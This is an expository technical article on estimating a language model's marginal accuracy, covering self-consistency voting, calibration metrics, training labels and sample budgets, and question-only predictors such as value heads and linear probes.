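# Training language models to predict their own marginal accuracy without repeated sampling

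## What marginal accuracy is and what it costs to sample

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate work, called a reasoning trace, before it gives a final answer. Because the random draws add up over hundreds or thousands of tokens, two traces for the same question can follow different steps and end at different answers.

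A reasoning model has a distribution over answers to a question, and each run draws one answer from it. The model's marginal accuracy on a question is the probability that it answers correctly, averaged over all the traces it might write. This probability helps people decide whether to trust the model with a question, hand the question to a person, or use more compute on it. The direct way to estimate it is to run the model many times and count the right answers, which takes a lot of compute. A method that takes less is to sample repeatedly only on a set of training questions, then train the model (or a small predictor attached to it) to estimate marginal accuracy on new questions in one pass.

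### The answer distribution

Write x for the question, r for a reasoning trace and a for a final answer. The probability that the model ends at a is

p(a|x) = Σ_r p(r|x) · p(a|x, r)

where the sum runs over all possible traces. Each trace contributes the probability of a after that trace, weighted by how likely the model is to write the trace at all. Statisticians call this summing-out "marginalizing", hence the name. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, use the same formula and point out that one finished completion shows only one of the traces, so it cannot reveal the total support an answer gets from the rest. Marginal accuracy is the part of this distribution that falls on correct answers:

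m(x) = Σ p(a|x), summed over the answers a that are correct.

*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls marginal accuracy "expected accuracy" and describes it as the share of correct answers among infinitely many samples.

Suppose that 60% of a model's traces for some word problem end at 42. In the other 40%, the model misreads the question and ends at 36. After either kind of trace, the model gives its answer a token probability of 0.99. A single run therefore gives a probability of 0.99, whether the answer is 42 or 36. The marginal probability of 42 is 0.6 × 0.99, plus at most 0.4 × 0.01 from the traces that favoured 36, so about 0.6. Marginal accuracy is about 0.6 if 42 is right and about 0.4 if 36 is right, both far below 0.99.

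The 0.99 is an accurate figure for p(a|x, r), the probability of this answer given this trace. All the uncertainty about the question is in p(r|x), the probability of the model writing that trace, and conditioning on a finished trace removes it. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about mathematical questions, where answer tokens can be highly likely even after wrong reasoning. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) demonstrates this on a small scale with models that take images as well as text. On 200 MathVista problems, the model reasoned and answered, then did so again with its earlier text still in view. The first answer had a probability clearly below 1. After one more round the probability rose to nearly 1, although the model had received no new information about the problem.

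*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) describes the process as a sequence of distributions over the final answer, one for each prefix of the trace, from the empty prefix to the full text. If each distribution averages over every way of finishing the trace from that point, the sequence in the example starts at 60/40 and ends at 99/1 in favor of one answer or the other.

The probability of 42 as an immediate reply, which can be looked up without sampling a trace, need not match its average probability over the model's reasoning traces. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (Kim, Falet and colleagues, 2025) uses separate symbols for the two.

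### Sampling traces and taking a vote

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the standard way of using many traces. They drew 40 traces per question and kept only the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, this majority vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the model's own probability for the text, normalized for length, gave a similar 74.1%, because the model assigned nearly the same probability to right and wrong solutions.

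Majority voting and estimating marginal accuracy use the same samples for different purposes. In the 42/36 example, a vote over 11 traces picks 42 about 75% of the time, against 60% for a single trace. This helps if 42 is right, but if 36 is right, accuracy falls from 40% to about 25%, and more traces push it further towards zero. Voting also requires a way to match equivalent answers automatically. As Arzhantsev and colleagues note, two computer programs can implement the same solution with different names and structure, so counting identical strings splits their votes.

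Wang and colleagues also found that the share of traces agreeing with the winning answer tracked accuracy closely on GSM8K, and suggested using it as a measure of uncertainty. Here the number of samples starts to matter a great deal. Each trace is like the toss of a coin that lands on "correct" with probability m, so the average over k traces has a standard error of

√( m(1 − m) / k )

At m = 0.5, the standard error is 0.16 for 10 samples and 0.05 for 100. Halving the error takes four times as many samples, and an error of 0.01 would take 2,500. Even ten correct answers out of ten leave the marginal accuracy uncertain. A model with a marginal accuracy of 0.95 gets that result about 60% of the time, but one with 0.8 still gets it about 11% of the time. Wang and colleagues could recommend 5 or 10 paths as a starting point because a vote only has to find the most common answer, while estimating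 that answer's probability reliably takes more samples.

The price of a sample has meanwhile gone up, since a reasoning model may take a long time over each trace. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), a confidence that has to wait for the finished response takes tens to hundreds of seconds to arrive. At one minute per trace, 100 traces are 100 minutes of generation. Running them side by side shortens the wait but leaves the computing bill as it was. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, list the places where this hurts most:

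- On phones and other small devices, memory, waiting time and battery are all short.
- Through a commercial interface, every extra generation costs money.
- In an agent, a system that takes many actions in a row, the question "how sure is the model?" may come up before every step. Fifty steps at 100 samples each come to 5,000 traces for one task.

One study tested 36 pairings of a model with a dataset, with 1,000 questions in each. It drew 101 responses per question, or over 3.6 million in total.

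*Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) tested a popular method for saving compute by dropping unpromising traces early. The method keeps or stops a trace according to its lowest average token confidence in any window of 2,048 tokens. Mallappa drew 16 traces for each of 500 mathematics problems from a small open model. Ranking the traces by length alone worked as well as ranking them by confidence, or better, and after adjusting for length, the confidence score did not help predict correctness. For stopping early, nothing she tried beat simply sampling fewer traces. She tested one small model on one kind of question, so the method may work better in other settings. Ma and colleagues, for instance, got better-calibrated estimates by averaging token probabilities over the whole response than from the answer tokens alone, though they were scoring single answers to easier problems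 rather than choosing among long traces.

### Marginal accuracy, agreement and correctness

Three quantities turn up under the name "confidence", and much confusion in this literature comes from swapping one for another.

Marginal accuracy is a property of a question and a model together, so it doesn't change with the outcome of any particular run. Measuring it requires an answer key.

Zollo and colleagues define an answer's agreement rate, also called self-consistency, as the probability that an independent response to the same question reaches an equivalent answer. They estimate it by comparing the given answer with k − 1 new ones. Its main attraction is that it needs no answer key.

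Trace-level correctness is whether one particular answer, reached by one particular trace, is right. It is 1 or 0.

The running example, with the stray 1% left out, separates them:

| Right answer | This trace ends at | Marginal accuracy | Agreement rate | Trace-level correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 42 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 42 | 36 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 36 | 42 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 36 | 36 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

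An answer's agreement rate equals the marginal accuracy when the answer is right, but otherwise it measures only how often the model makes that error. If a model misreads a question and gives the same wrong answer in nine out of ten traces, that answer has an agreement rate of 0.9, but the marginal accuracy is at most 0.1. Without an answer key, more sampling can't reveal the discrepancy.

Marginal accuracy is defined before the model starts to reason because it doesn't depend on any particular run, whereas agreement rate and correctness are defined only once there is an answer. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) makes the same distinction between uncertainty about a query and uncertainty given the query and the realized reasoning. *CALIBER* (2026) trains confidence before reasoning to match the success rate over a group of attempts, and confidence after reasoning to match the correctness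 of the one answer. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* reports that an early estimate takes 25 to 44 milliseconds, three to four orders of magnitude faster than waiting for the response. But an early estimate gives every response to a question the same score, so it cannot separate a good answer from a bad one.

A model's marginal accuracy on a problem predicts its future attempts better than knowing whether one particular answer was right. Yang and colleagues took 500 competition mathematics problems and predicted, for each, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − m)^k, where m is the marginal accuracy. When they used the true marginal accuracy of Qwen3-8B (an open model from Alibaba), the mean squared error was essentially zero. When they replaced m with the correctness of a single answer, 1 or 0, the error was 0.054 for one attempt and 0.154 for 64. A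 single answer can be right or wrong by luck, and the formula magnifies the resulting error as k grows.

### Scoring a confidence estimate

A confidence estimate is calibrated if, among answers that get 70%, about 70% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort n answers into bins by confidence, and in each bin compare the average confidence with the share of answers that are right:

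ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · | accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b |

Studies bin answers differently, so their ECE values are only roughly comparable. *Probability is Not Enough* uses bins of equal width, while Zollo and colleagues use 12 bins with equal numbers of answers.

The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared gap between each confidence c_i and its outcome z_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

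Brier = (1/n) · Σ_i (c_i − z_i)²

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, concerns ranking alone. Take every pair made of one right and one wrong answer:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has the higher confidence + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

Suppose there are ten answers, six of them right, and three ways of scoring them. The "graded" estimate gives 0.8 to five answers, four of them right, and 0.4 to the other five, two of them right. The "constant" estimate gives every answer 0.6, the average accuracy. The "inflated" estimate ranks the answers in the same order as the graded estimate but replaces 0.8 with 0.99 and 0.4 with 0.95.

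| Estimate | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Constant | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Inflated | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

The constant estimate has a perfect ECE but is useless for deciding which answers to trust. The inflated estimate ranks answers exactly as well as the graded one, but its values are badly wrong as probabilities. Recalibration, a one-dimensional rescaling, could fix the inflated estimate but not the constant one. The Brier score penalizes both faults, so a low ECE reported without a Brier score or an AUROC deserves some suspicion.

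This happens with real models too. Zollo and colleagues point out that a method can look calibrated because its confidence is always high and the model is usually right, but that it stops looking calibrated on harder questions. The confidence that models stated in words had an ECE of 0.135 on their mathematics tasks and 0.401 on their question-answering tasks. Averaged over all 36 pairings, the probability of the answer tokens had an ECE of 0.296, a Brier score of 0.297 and an AUROC of 0.622, while agreement over 100 samples scored 0.090, 0.125 and 0.836. A method that could imitate sampling with less compute would gain the same improvement.

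A perfect estimate of marginal accuracy still does not get a Brier score of zero when the outcomes are single answers. For any confidence c on a question with marginal accuracy m, the expected squared error against one random answer is

(c − m)² + m(1 − m)

In the running example, with 42 right and c = 0.6, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.24. Yang and colleagues prove that, in general, the Brier score against single outcomes and the Brier score against marginal accuracy differ by the variance of the outcomes. Two studies that report "the Brier score" may therefore be reporting different quantities.

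AUROC can be misleading in a similar way. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes pooled AUROC, computed over all answers to all questions, from within-question AUROC, which compares right and wrong answers to the same question. For example, two questions might have marginal accuracies of 0.9 and 0.1, with ten answers to each, nine right on the easy question and one right on the hard one. An estimator that outputs exactly 0.9 and 0.1 gets a pooled AUROC of 0.90. Its within-question AUROC is 0.5, because all ten answers to a question get the same score. The estimator separates easy questions from hard ones but doesn't help pick a right answer from the ten.

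### What amortizing means

Amortizing a computation means doing it once and reusing the result many times. An amortized estimate of confidence comes from a predictor that learned from sampled answers during training and needs no repeated sampling afterwards. In 2022, Wang and colleagues proposed a similar idea, using majority votes to produce better training data so that a model could answer more accurately in a single run.

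Kim and colleagues give an example from a related problem, finding the faulty steps in a chain of reasoning. They first run a slow search over true-or-false labels for the steps, guided by the known correct answer. Then they fine-tune a language model on the labels the search found. The trained model can label the steps of new chains without searching or knowing the correct answer.

The arithmetic for confidence is similar. Drawing 100 traces for each of 1,000 training questions takes 100,000 traces. Sampling at the point of use would take about 100 traces for every new question, so it would use as many traces as training after roughly 1,000 questions. After a million questions, the training traces would amount to about 0.1% of what sampling would have used. But sampling offers a guarantee that a trained predictor lacks. The error of a sampled estimate follows the formula above on any question,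 including new kinds of question, and shrinks as k grows. A trained predictor's error on a new question depends on how much that question has in common with its training questions.

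## The training labels and how many samples they need

To train a predictor of marginal accuracy, researchers first label each training question with a number. They use several kinds of number, and the choice determines whether they need an answer key and what the trained predictor estimates.

### Kinds of label

The label that takes the least compute is a single outcome, recorded as 1 if the model's answer matches the key and 0 if it doesn't. Running the model k times and recording the share of correct answers gives a finer label, which also needs the key. The agreement rate needs no key, only a way to tell whether two answers match. Semantic entropy needs no key either. It is computed by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and taking −Σ p log p over the groups, where p is a group's share of the samples. The result is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing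 and grows as their meanings vary more.

In the running example, where 60% of traces end at 42 and 40% at 36, the labels come out as follows if 42 is right:

| Label | What it needs | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Single outcome | one sample, answer key | 1 in 60% of runs, 0 in 40% |
| Share of correct samples | k samples, answer key | about 0.6 |
| Agreement rate | two or more samples, answer matching | about 0.6 for an answer of 42, 0.4 for 36 |
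| Semantic entropy | k samples, grouping by meaning | about 0.67 |

If the correct answer is 36, only the two labels that use the answer key change. Entropy is not a probability, so it must be converted to one before it can serve as a confidence.

Papers define agreement slightly differently. The formula in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) counts an answer as matching itself, so an answer compared with one other sample scores 0.5 even if the two differ. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) defines confidence as the share of samples in the largest group of equivalent answers, which is 0.6 in the example.

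The term "self-consistency" is misleading here, because several papers use it for the share of samples that are correct. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and called the number of correct answers "self-consistency". He described the resulting targets as coming from the model's own sampling, "not from an external correctness oracle", but counting correct answers requires knowing the right one. In *Position*, an essay on training models for consistency, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) also treat the share of correct samples as a form of self-consistency, though they note that it requires outside ground truth.

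The two quantities perform very differently. Cacioli's count had an AUROC of 0.999 on held-out TriviaQA questions, since a model that answers a question correctly ten times out of ten will almost surely answer it correctly on the next attempt. On the same benchmark, Zollo and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.894 for true agreement over 100 samples, across five Qwen3 models. The two studies used different models, but a near-perfect score for "self-consistency" is a good reason to check whether it was computed using an answer key.

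### Why one noisy label is enough

A predictor can learn from a single outcome per question because it learns from many questions at once, and the errors in their labels cancel out. The error on any one question can be large. If the marginal accuracy is 0.6, the label is still 0 or 1, so it is off by at least 0.4.

Let ȳ be the average of k outcomes for one question, m the question's marginal accuracy and f the predictor's estimate. Split the predictor's error against the label into two parts:

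f − ȳ = (f − m) + (m − ȳ)

Squaring this gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because ȳ equals m on average and the predictor has no way of knowing which way the samples happened to fall. The variance of ȳ is m(1 − m)/k, so the earlier formula for the squared error against a single answer becomes

E[(f − ȳ)²] = E[(f − m)²] + E[m(1 − m)]/k

The choice of f affects only the first term on the right, E[(f − m)²]. The second term is noise that depends on the questions and on k. The f that minimizes the whole expression therefore also minimizes the first term, so the best predictor is the same with 1, 10 or 1,000 samples per question. If the predictor's inputs are identical for some questions, its best estimate for them is their average marginal accuracy.

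The same holds for log loss, the usual loss for training a model on yes/no outcomes:

−[ȳ log f + (1 − ȳ) log(1 − f)]

This expression is linear in ȳ, so averaging over the random samples replaces ȳ with m. The result doesn't depend on the number of samples, and its minimum is at f = m. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) relied on this linearity in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They drew 30 answers per question, and if 20 were right, their training set contained 20 copies of the question marked "I know" and 10 marked "I don't know". The total loss over the 30 copies is 30 times the loss for a single label of 2/3.

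Agreement works the same way with just two answers. Let B be 1 if a second, independent answer matches the first and 0 otherwise. Given the question and the first answer, B is 1 with probability s, the first answer's agreement rate. Hence

E[(f − B)²] = E[(f − s)²] + E[s(1 − s)]

and the log loss again has its minimum at f = s. Zollo and colleagues built their calibration method on this fact. The second answer has to stay out of the predictor's inputs, otherwise the predictor could just check whether the two match.

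Replacing the outcomes with a majority vote is a common choice that breaks the argument. At m = 0.6, a vote over 11 outcomes gives the label 1 about 75% of the time, so the best predictor outputs about 0.75 instead of 0.6, and its output moves towards 1 with more votes. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) proves a related result about human annotators. Majority votes are not enough to recover the model that produced them unless the analyst knows in advance how many labels went into each vote and how the underlying score translates into a probability. The individual labels are enough to recover the model without that knowledge.

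The other choice is to penalize the absolute error |f − y| rather than its square. For single outcomes at m = 0.6, the expected absolute error is 0.6(1 − f) + 0.4f, which is smallest at f = 1. Predicting the median label minimizes the expected absolute error, and the median of a set of zeros and ones is nearly always 0 or 1.

### Spending a fixed budget of samples

If every k has the same ideal predictor, the remaining question is which k gets a real predictor closest to it for a given amount of compute. Practice varies enormously. A comparison in *ConfTuner* (2025), which introduces a method for training models to state their confidence, gives these figures:

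| Method | Training questions | Samples per question | Total samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfTuner | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |
| LACIE | 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
| SaySelf | 90,000 | 100 | 9,000,000 |

Take a simple case, a linear predictor with d adjustable weights, fitted by least squares to n questions. A standard approximation from statistics puts its excess error, meaning how much worse it does than the best possible linear predictor, at about d·v/n. Here v is the variance of the labels around that best predictor. It has two sources: real differences between questions that the predictor's inputs fail to explain, say 0.10, and the sampling noise in the labels, say 0.05 for one sample and 0.05/k for k. With a budget of T samples, k samples per question leave n = T/k questions, so

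excess error ≈ d · (0.10 + 0.05/k) · k/T = (d/T) · (0.10k + 0.05)

The last bracket is 0.15 for k = 1 and 1.05 for k = 10, which is seven times as large. With 100 weights and 10,000 samples, the excess error is 0.0015 if each of 10,000 questions is sampled once, and 0.0105 if each of 1,000 questions is sampled ten times. Taking ten samples per question reduces the variance of each label by only 30%, from 0.15 to 0.105, but leaves one tenth as many questions.

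Cacioli's counts allow a rough check of the 0.10 and 0.05 in the example. On his 2,000 questions, the model was right all ten times on 48.2%, wrong all ten times on 36.5%, and gave mixed results on the other 15.4%. Since m(1 − m) never exceeds 0.25, the mixed questions add at most 0.04 to the average sampling variance, and the rest probably add little. The model got 57% of its held-out questions right, so a single outcome has a total variance of about 0.245. Subtracting the sampling variance leaves around 0.2 for real differences between questions, and a predictor that explained half of that would leave 0.10. But this is a small model recalling trivia. A reasoning model on problems near the limit of its ability may have far more questions with mixed results, and so more sampling noise.

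The factor of 7 also rests on several assumptions:

- New questions cost nothing, and there are enough of them.
- The extra questions are of the same kind as those on which people will use the predictor.
- The predictor has a fixed number of weights, far fewer than there are questions, and cannot memorize individual labels.
- The samples are independent, and checking an answer costs next to nothing.

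Questions often cost money, especially when an expert has to write the answer key. If a question costs as much as c samples, the budget buys T/(k + c) questions, and the excess error is proportional to (k + c)(0.10 + 0.05/k), which is smallest at k = √(c/2). At c = 50, the best choice is 5 samples per question. If the set of questions is fixed, the error is proportional to 0.10 + 0.05/k, so each additional sample per question reduces it. But this factor can fall by at most a third, from 0.15 at k = 1 to 0.10, because sampling does not reduce the differences that the predictor cannot explain.

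Zollo and colleagues provide the closest empirical test. Their estimator learned from 800 generated responses and had a lower ECE than regressions on averaged agreement rates that used ten times as many. Both used the same 400 questions, so the result doesn't show a benefit from more questions. Most of the gap probably comes from a recalibration step that the regressions lacked, since the estimator's ECE roughly doubled without it. More samples on the same questions did improve AUROC, which rose from 0.685 with two responses per training question to 0.708 with five, as expected.

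Research on human annotation also mostly favors labeling many examples once over labeling fewer examples several times. Khetan and Lipton (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, proved that this is better if the annotators are good enough. *Don't Label Twice* (2024) contains a similar theorem about finding the better of two classifiers on a budget. However, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, trained classifiers to compare poker hands and to recognize handwritten digits with artificially corrupted labels, and found that re-sampling old examples became more useful relative to collecting new ones as the labels got noisier.

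Their result doesn't directly contradict the budget example, because their classifiers had to find the one correct class and the noise hid it. For a confidence predictor, an outcome of 0 on a question with m = 0.6 is a valid draw from the distribution it has to learn. The memorization problem still applies to confidence predictors. When Cacioli fine-tuned his model on confidence targets shuffled at random among the questions, the training loss fell as low as it did with the real targets, and he concluded that the model had memorized both sets. A model that can memorize shuffled targets can also memorize the random outcome of a single sample, so the case for k = 1 is stronger for a small predictor than for fine-tuning a whole language model over several passes.

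None of this applies when sampling at inference time, because each question needs its own accurate estimate and there are no other questions to average over. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), the AUROC of agreement on psychology questions, averaged over three models, rose from 0.633 with 2 samples to 0.700 with 5 and 0.725 with 8.

### When agreement misstates accuracy

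Agreement labels save the cost of an answer key, but they train the predictor towards a different number. In the 42/36 example, 60% of sampled answers have an agreement rate of 0.6 and the other 40% have a rate of 0.4. The average agreement of a sampled answer is therefore

0.6² + 0.4² = 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52

Accuracy is 0.6 or 0.4, depending on which answer is right, so agreement understates it in one case and overstates it in the other.

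The size and direction of the gap depend on how the wrong answers are distributed. The average agreement is m² + (1 − m)² if the wrong answers are all the same, and close to m² if no two of them match.

| Marginal accuracy | Average agreement, one shared wrong answer | Average agreement, wrong answers all different |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.01 |

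Average agreement can overstate accuracy only when the model's most common answer is wrong. The overstatement is largest in the bottom row, where the question gets the same label, 0.82, as the question in the top row.

For individual answers, Zollo and colleagues bound the gap between confidence and accuracy. Among answers with the same reported confidence, this gap is at most the gap between confidence and agreement plus the gap between agreement and accuracy. More training data shrinks only the gap between confidence and agreement. Suppose a predictor assigns 0.9 confidence to a group of answers whose agreement rate is 0.9, but half of the answers are shared misconceptions. The predictor is perfectly calibrated to agreement but overstates accuracy by 0.4.

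How often this happens depends on the subject. In the same study, agreement over 100 samples had an ECE of 0.037 on mathematics, about the same as the 0.038 for a predictor trained with an answer key. On question answering, the ECE was 0.144 for agreement and 0.064 for the predictor trained with the key. Models can apparently repeat false facts more consistently than arithmetic mistakes.

A compromise is to use the answer key once, to convert agreement into accuracy. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) sets each question's target to the observed accuracy of questions with the same consistency score, plus some noise. If only 70% of answers with an agreement rate of 0.9 are right, they all get a label near 0.7. This corrects the average overstatement, but wrong answers in the group still get the same label as right ones.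 Xi and colleagues instead use a probe's score as the label.

### Faults that more samples do not fix

Sampling noise averages out, but some errors, such as those from lucky guesses, bias labels in one direction. Kadavath and colleagues credit the researcher Owain Evans with the example of asking a model to name a composite integer between 1 and 100. About three quarters of the integers in that range are composite, so a model that picks at random gets a label of about 0.75 without knowing what a composite number is. That label is a correct estimate of marginal accuracy and is misleading only as a measure of knowledge. An agreement label would instead greatly underestimate the model's accuracy, because two random picks match only 1% of the time.

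Labels also depend on the sampling settings. Temperature sharpens or flattens the model's token probabilities before each draw. If the choice between 42 and 36 came down to a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the share of 42 from 0.60 to 0.69, and always taking the most likely token would raise it to 1. Kadavath and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, and Cacioli sampled at 0.7. Zollo and colleagues tried 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for the second answers in their training pairs, with two models, and saw little effect on the finished estimator, so modest differences may not matter much.

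The labels also depend on the prompt. Kadavath and colleagues put ten worked examples before each trivia question, mainly to get answers in a format they could grade by string comparison. A predictor trained on those labels estimates accuracy with the ten examples present, which may differ from accuracy on the question alone.

Grading errors also bias the labels. If a checker rejects one right answer in ten because of its wording, a question with a marginal accuracy of 0.9 gets an average label of 0.81, however many samples are used. Lenient checkers accept some wrong answers and so inflate the labels. For question answering, Zollo and colleagues accepted an answer if either it or the reference contained the other, so "York" would pass for "New York". To judge whether two answers agreed, they used a small language model to test whether each implied the other. This took at most 3% of the compute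 needed to generate one response and gave results similar to exact matching, with a modest gain on one dataset.

Turning the share of correct samples into a yes/no label also requires choosing a threshold. Kadavath and colleagues usually counted a question as known if more than half of the samples were right, but they sometimes used a quarter for GSM8K, where few questions passed the higher threshold. A question that the model gets right 30% of the time is therefore labeled known under the lower threshold but unknown under the higher one.

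Li, He and colleagues, in *From Sampling to Cognition*, object to the share of correct samples itself. A share of 0 out of 10 can mean ten identical wrong answers, a firm false belief, or ten different ones, which suggests guessing. Likewise, 6 out of 10 can mean one strong rival to the right answer or four scattered errors. They call these patterns stably wrong, dispersed wrong, stably flawed and dispersed flawed, and they adjust the label according to the entropy of the errors. With their default settings, and if the model never declines to answer, the adjusted labels for ten samples are:

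| Ten samples | Share correct | Adjusted label |
|---|---|---|
| Ten identical wrong answers | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ten different wrong answers | 0 | 0 |
| Six right, four identical wrong | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Six right, four different wrong | 0.6 | 0.66 |

The label in the top row is a strange estimate of the chance of success, because it goes up after the model has failed ten times in the same way. Li and colleagues want the label to reflect what the model believes, which is a different target from marginal accuracy, but they report that it predicts correctness better than the plain share does. In Llama-3-8B, confidence trained on the adjusted label had an ECE of 0.075 and an AUROC of 0.642, against 0.102 and 0.614 for the plain share. In Mistral-7B, the ECE was 0.078 against 0.148. However, their training reward penalizes the absolute gap between confidence and label, which pulls estimates towards the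 median label. If the runs with the plain share used the same reward, it may explain part of their disadvantage.

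## Predicting success from the question alone

Because marginal accuracy doesn't depend on any particular answer, a predictor can estimate it from the question alone, before the model writes its first token. A system can then send questions the model will probably get wrong to a stronger model or a person, without first spending compute on a reasoning trace. The drawback is that the predictor has to forecast an attempt that hasn't happened yet.

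### P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues trained the predictor that later work in this area builds on. Its output, which they called P(IK) for the probability that "I know" the answer, estimates marginal accuracy. They trained it on the right and wrong samples described earlier, 30 per question.

The estimate comes from a value head, an extra output on the language model. Every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers (often several thousand) that each layer of the network updates in turn. The model's normal output turns the last layer's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The value head turns it into a single number z, which the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps to a probability. The head gives a value at every token, but Kadavath and colleagues trained it only at the last token of the input, where the hidden state can draw on the whole question.

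They fine-tuned the whole model along with the head, using log loss (also called cross-entropy), at sizes up to 52 billion parameters (the network's adjustable weights). They used an unusually large batch of 7,680 examples per training step, which they found important because the labels were so noisy. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the predictor is a different network from the one whose answers supplied the labels, and using both means running two networks.

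On held-out TriviaQA questions, the 52B predictor had an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151. Training on four tasks together gave these results on held-out questions from the same four tasks:

| Task | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (filling in a missing word in a passage) | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.881 | 0.109 |

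The larger predictors were also very well calibrated on TriviaQA. Both scores are computed against a true value of 1 if more than half of the 30 samples were right and 0 otherwise, so even a perfect estimate of marginal accuracy would have a Brier score above zero.

Kadavath and colleagues also trained the model to write its confidence, answering "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with 0%, 10% and so on up to 100%. They hoped this format would let the model learn new kinds of question from a few examples in the prompt. Early experiments showed no major gains, and the head could give a value at any token, so they kept the head. They still thought the written version was worth returning to, so their choice of the head is only weak evidence against it.

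### Building a probe

Other groups have since trained a small classifier, called a probe, on a language model's hidden states without changing the model's weights. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, mostly with factual questions. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) tested them on mathematics and programming. Its models included OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model with low, medium and high effort settings.

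The work starts with the labels, and the two groups chose labels that lead to different estimates:

| Work | Label for each question | What an ideal predictor would output |
|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | 30 outcomes at temperature 1 | marginal accuracy |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | one outcome at temperature 0 | the chance that the temperature-0 answer is right |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues, first version | share correct among 5 or 50 samples | marginal accuracy |
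| Lugoloobi and colleagues, second version | whether a majority vote of 5 is right | the chance that the vote is right |

At temperature 0 the model gives one fixed answer, whatever its marginal accuracy. A majority vote of five samples distorts the estimate less, raising an accuracy of 0.6 to about 0.68 if all the wrong answers are the same.

Next, the model reads each question once, without generating anything, and the researchers save its hidden states. Each hidden state contains information only from its own token and earlier ones, so researchers have to use one from the end of the question or later. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used the last token of the prompt. Prompts for chat models have a few fixed tokens after the question that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried each of these and found that the best one varied between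 models. For gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, it was always the last token, while for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, it was usually four tokens earlier.

The choice of layer matters more. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared every second layer of the small models and every fourth layer of the large ones, using 10,000 trivia questions set aside for this. Early layers predicted poorly, AUROC levelled off around the middle of the network, and the best layer was usually between the middle and the end.

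Then comes the fit itself. The simplest method averages the hidden states h of the questions that the model got right, averages those it got wrong, and takes the difference:

w = μ_right − μ_wrong

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. With only two numbers per hidden state, if the averages are (2, 1) and (0, 1), then w is (2, 0) and the midpoint is (1, 1). A new question at (1.5, 3) gets a score of 0.5, on the "right" side. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues chose this method to test whether the model's states separate the two groups along a straight line. It needs very little data. As few as 160 questions gave solid results, and 2,560 matched the full training set of 48,540.

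Lugoloobi and colleagues instead searched for the weights w that minimize

Σ_i (w · h_i − y_i)² + α‖w‖²

where y_i is the share of correct samples for question i. For yes/no labels they replaced the squared error with the log loss. The second term, L2 regularization, penalizes large weights. Probes need it because they often have more weights than training questions. On problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), for example, there were only 640 training questions, and with that few an unpenalized probe can match any set of labels exactly, including random ones.

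They fitted a separate probe for each combination of layer, token position and α (eight values from 0.001 to 10,000), and kept the one that did best on a validation set. Picking the best of hundreds of probes favors lucky ones, especially if the validation set is small. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, the selected probe had an AUROC of 0.891 on the validation set and 0.846 on the test set. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with 149 validation questions, AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.679.

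The winning score still has to be converted into a probability. Lugoloobi and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits two numbers, a and b, on the validation set so that σ(a · score + b) matches the observed accuracy as closely as possible. The ranking stays the same as long as a is positive. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues skipped this step, so their scores rank questions but aren't probabilities.

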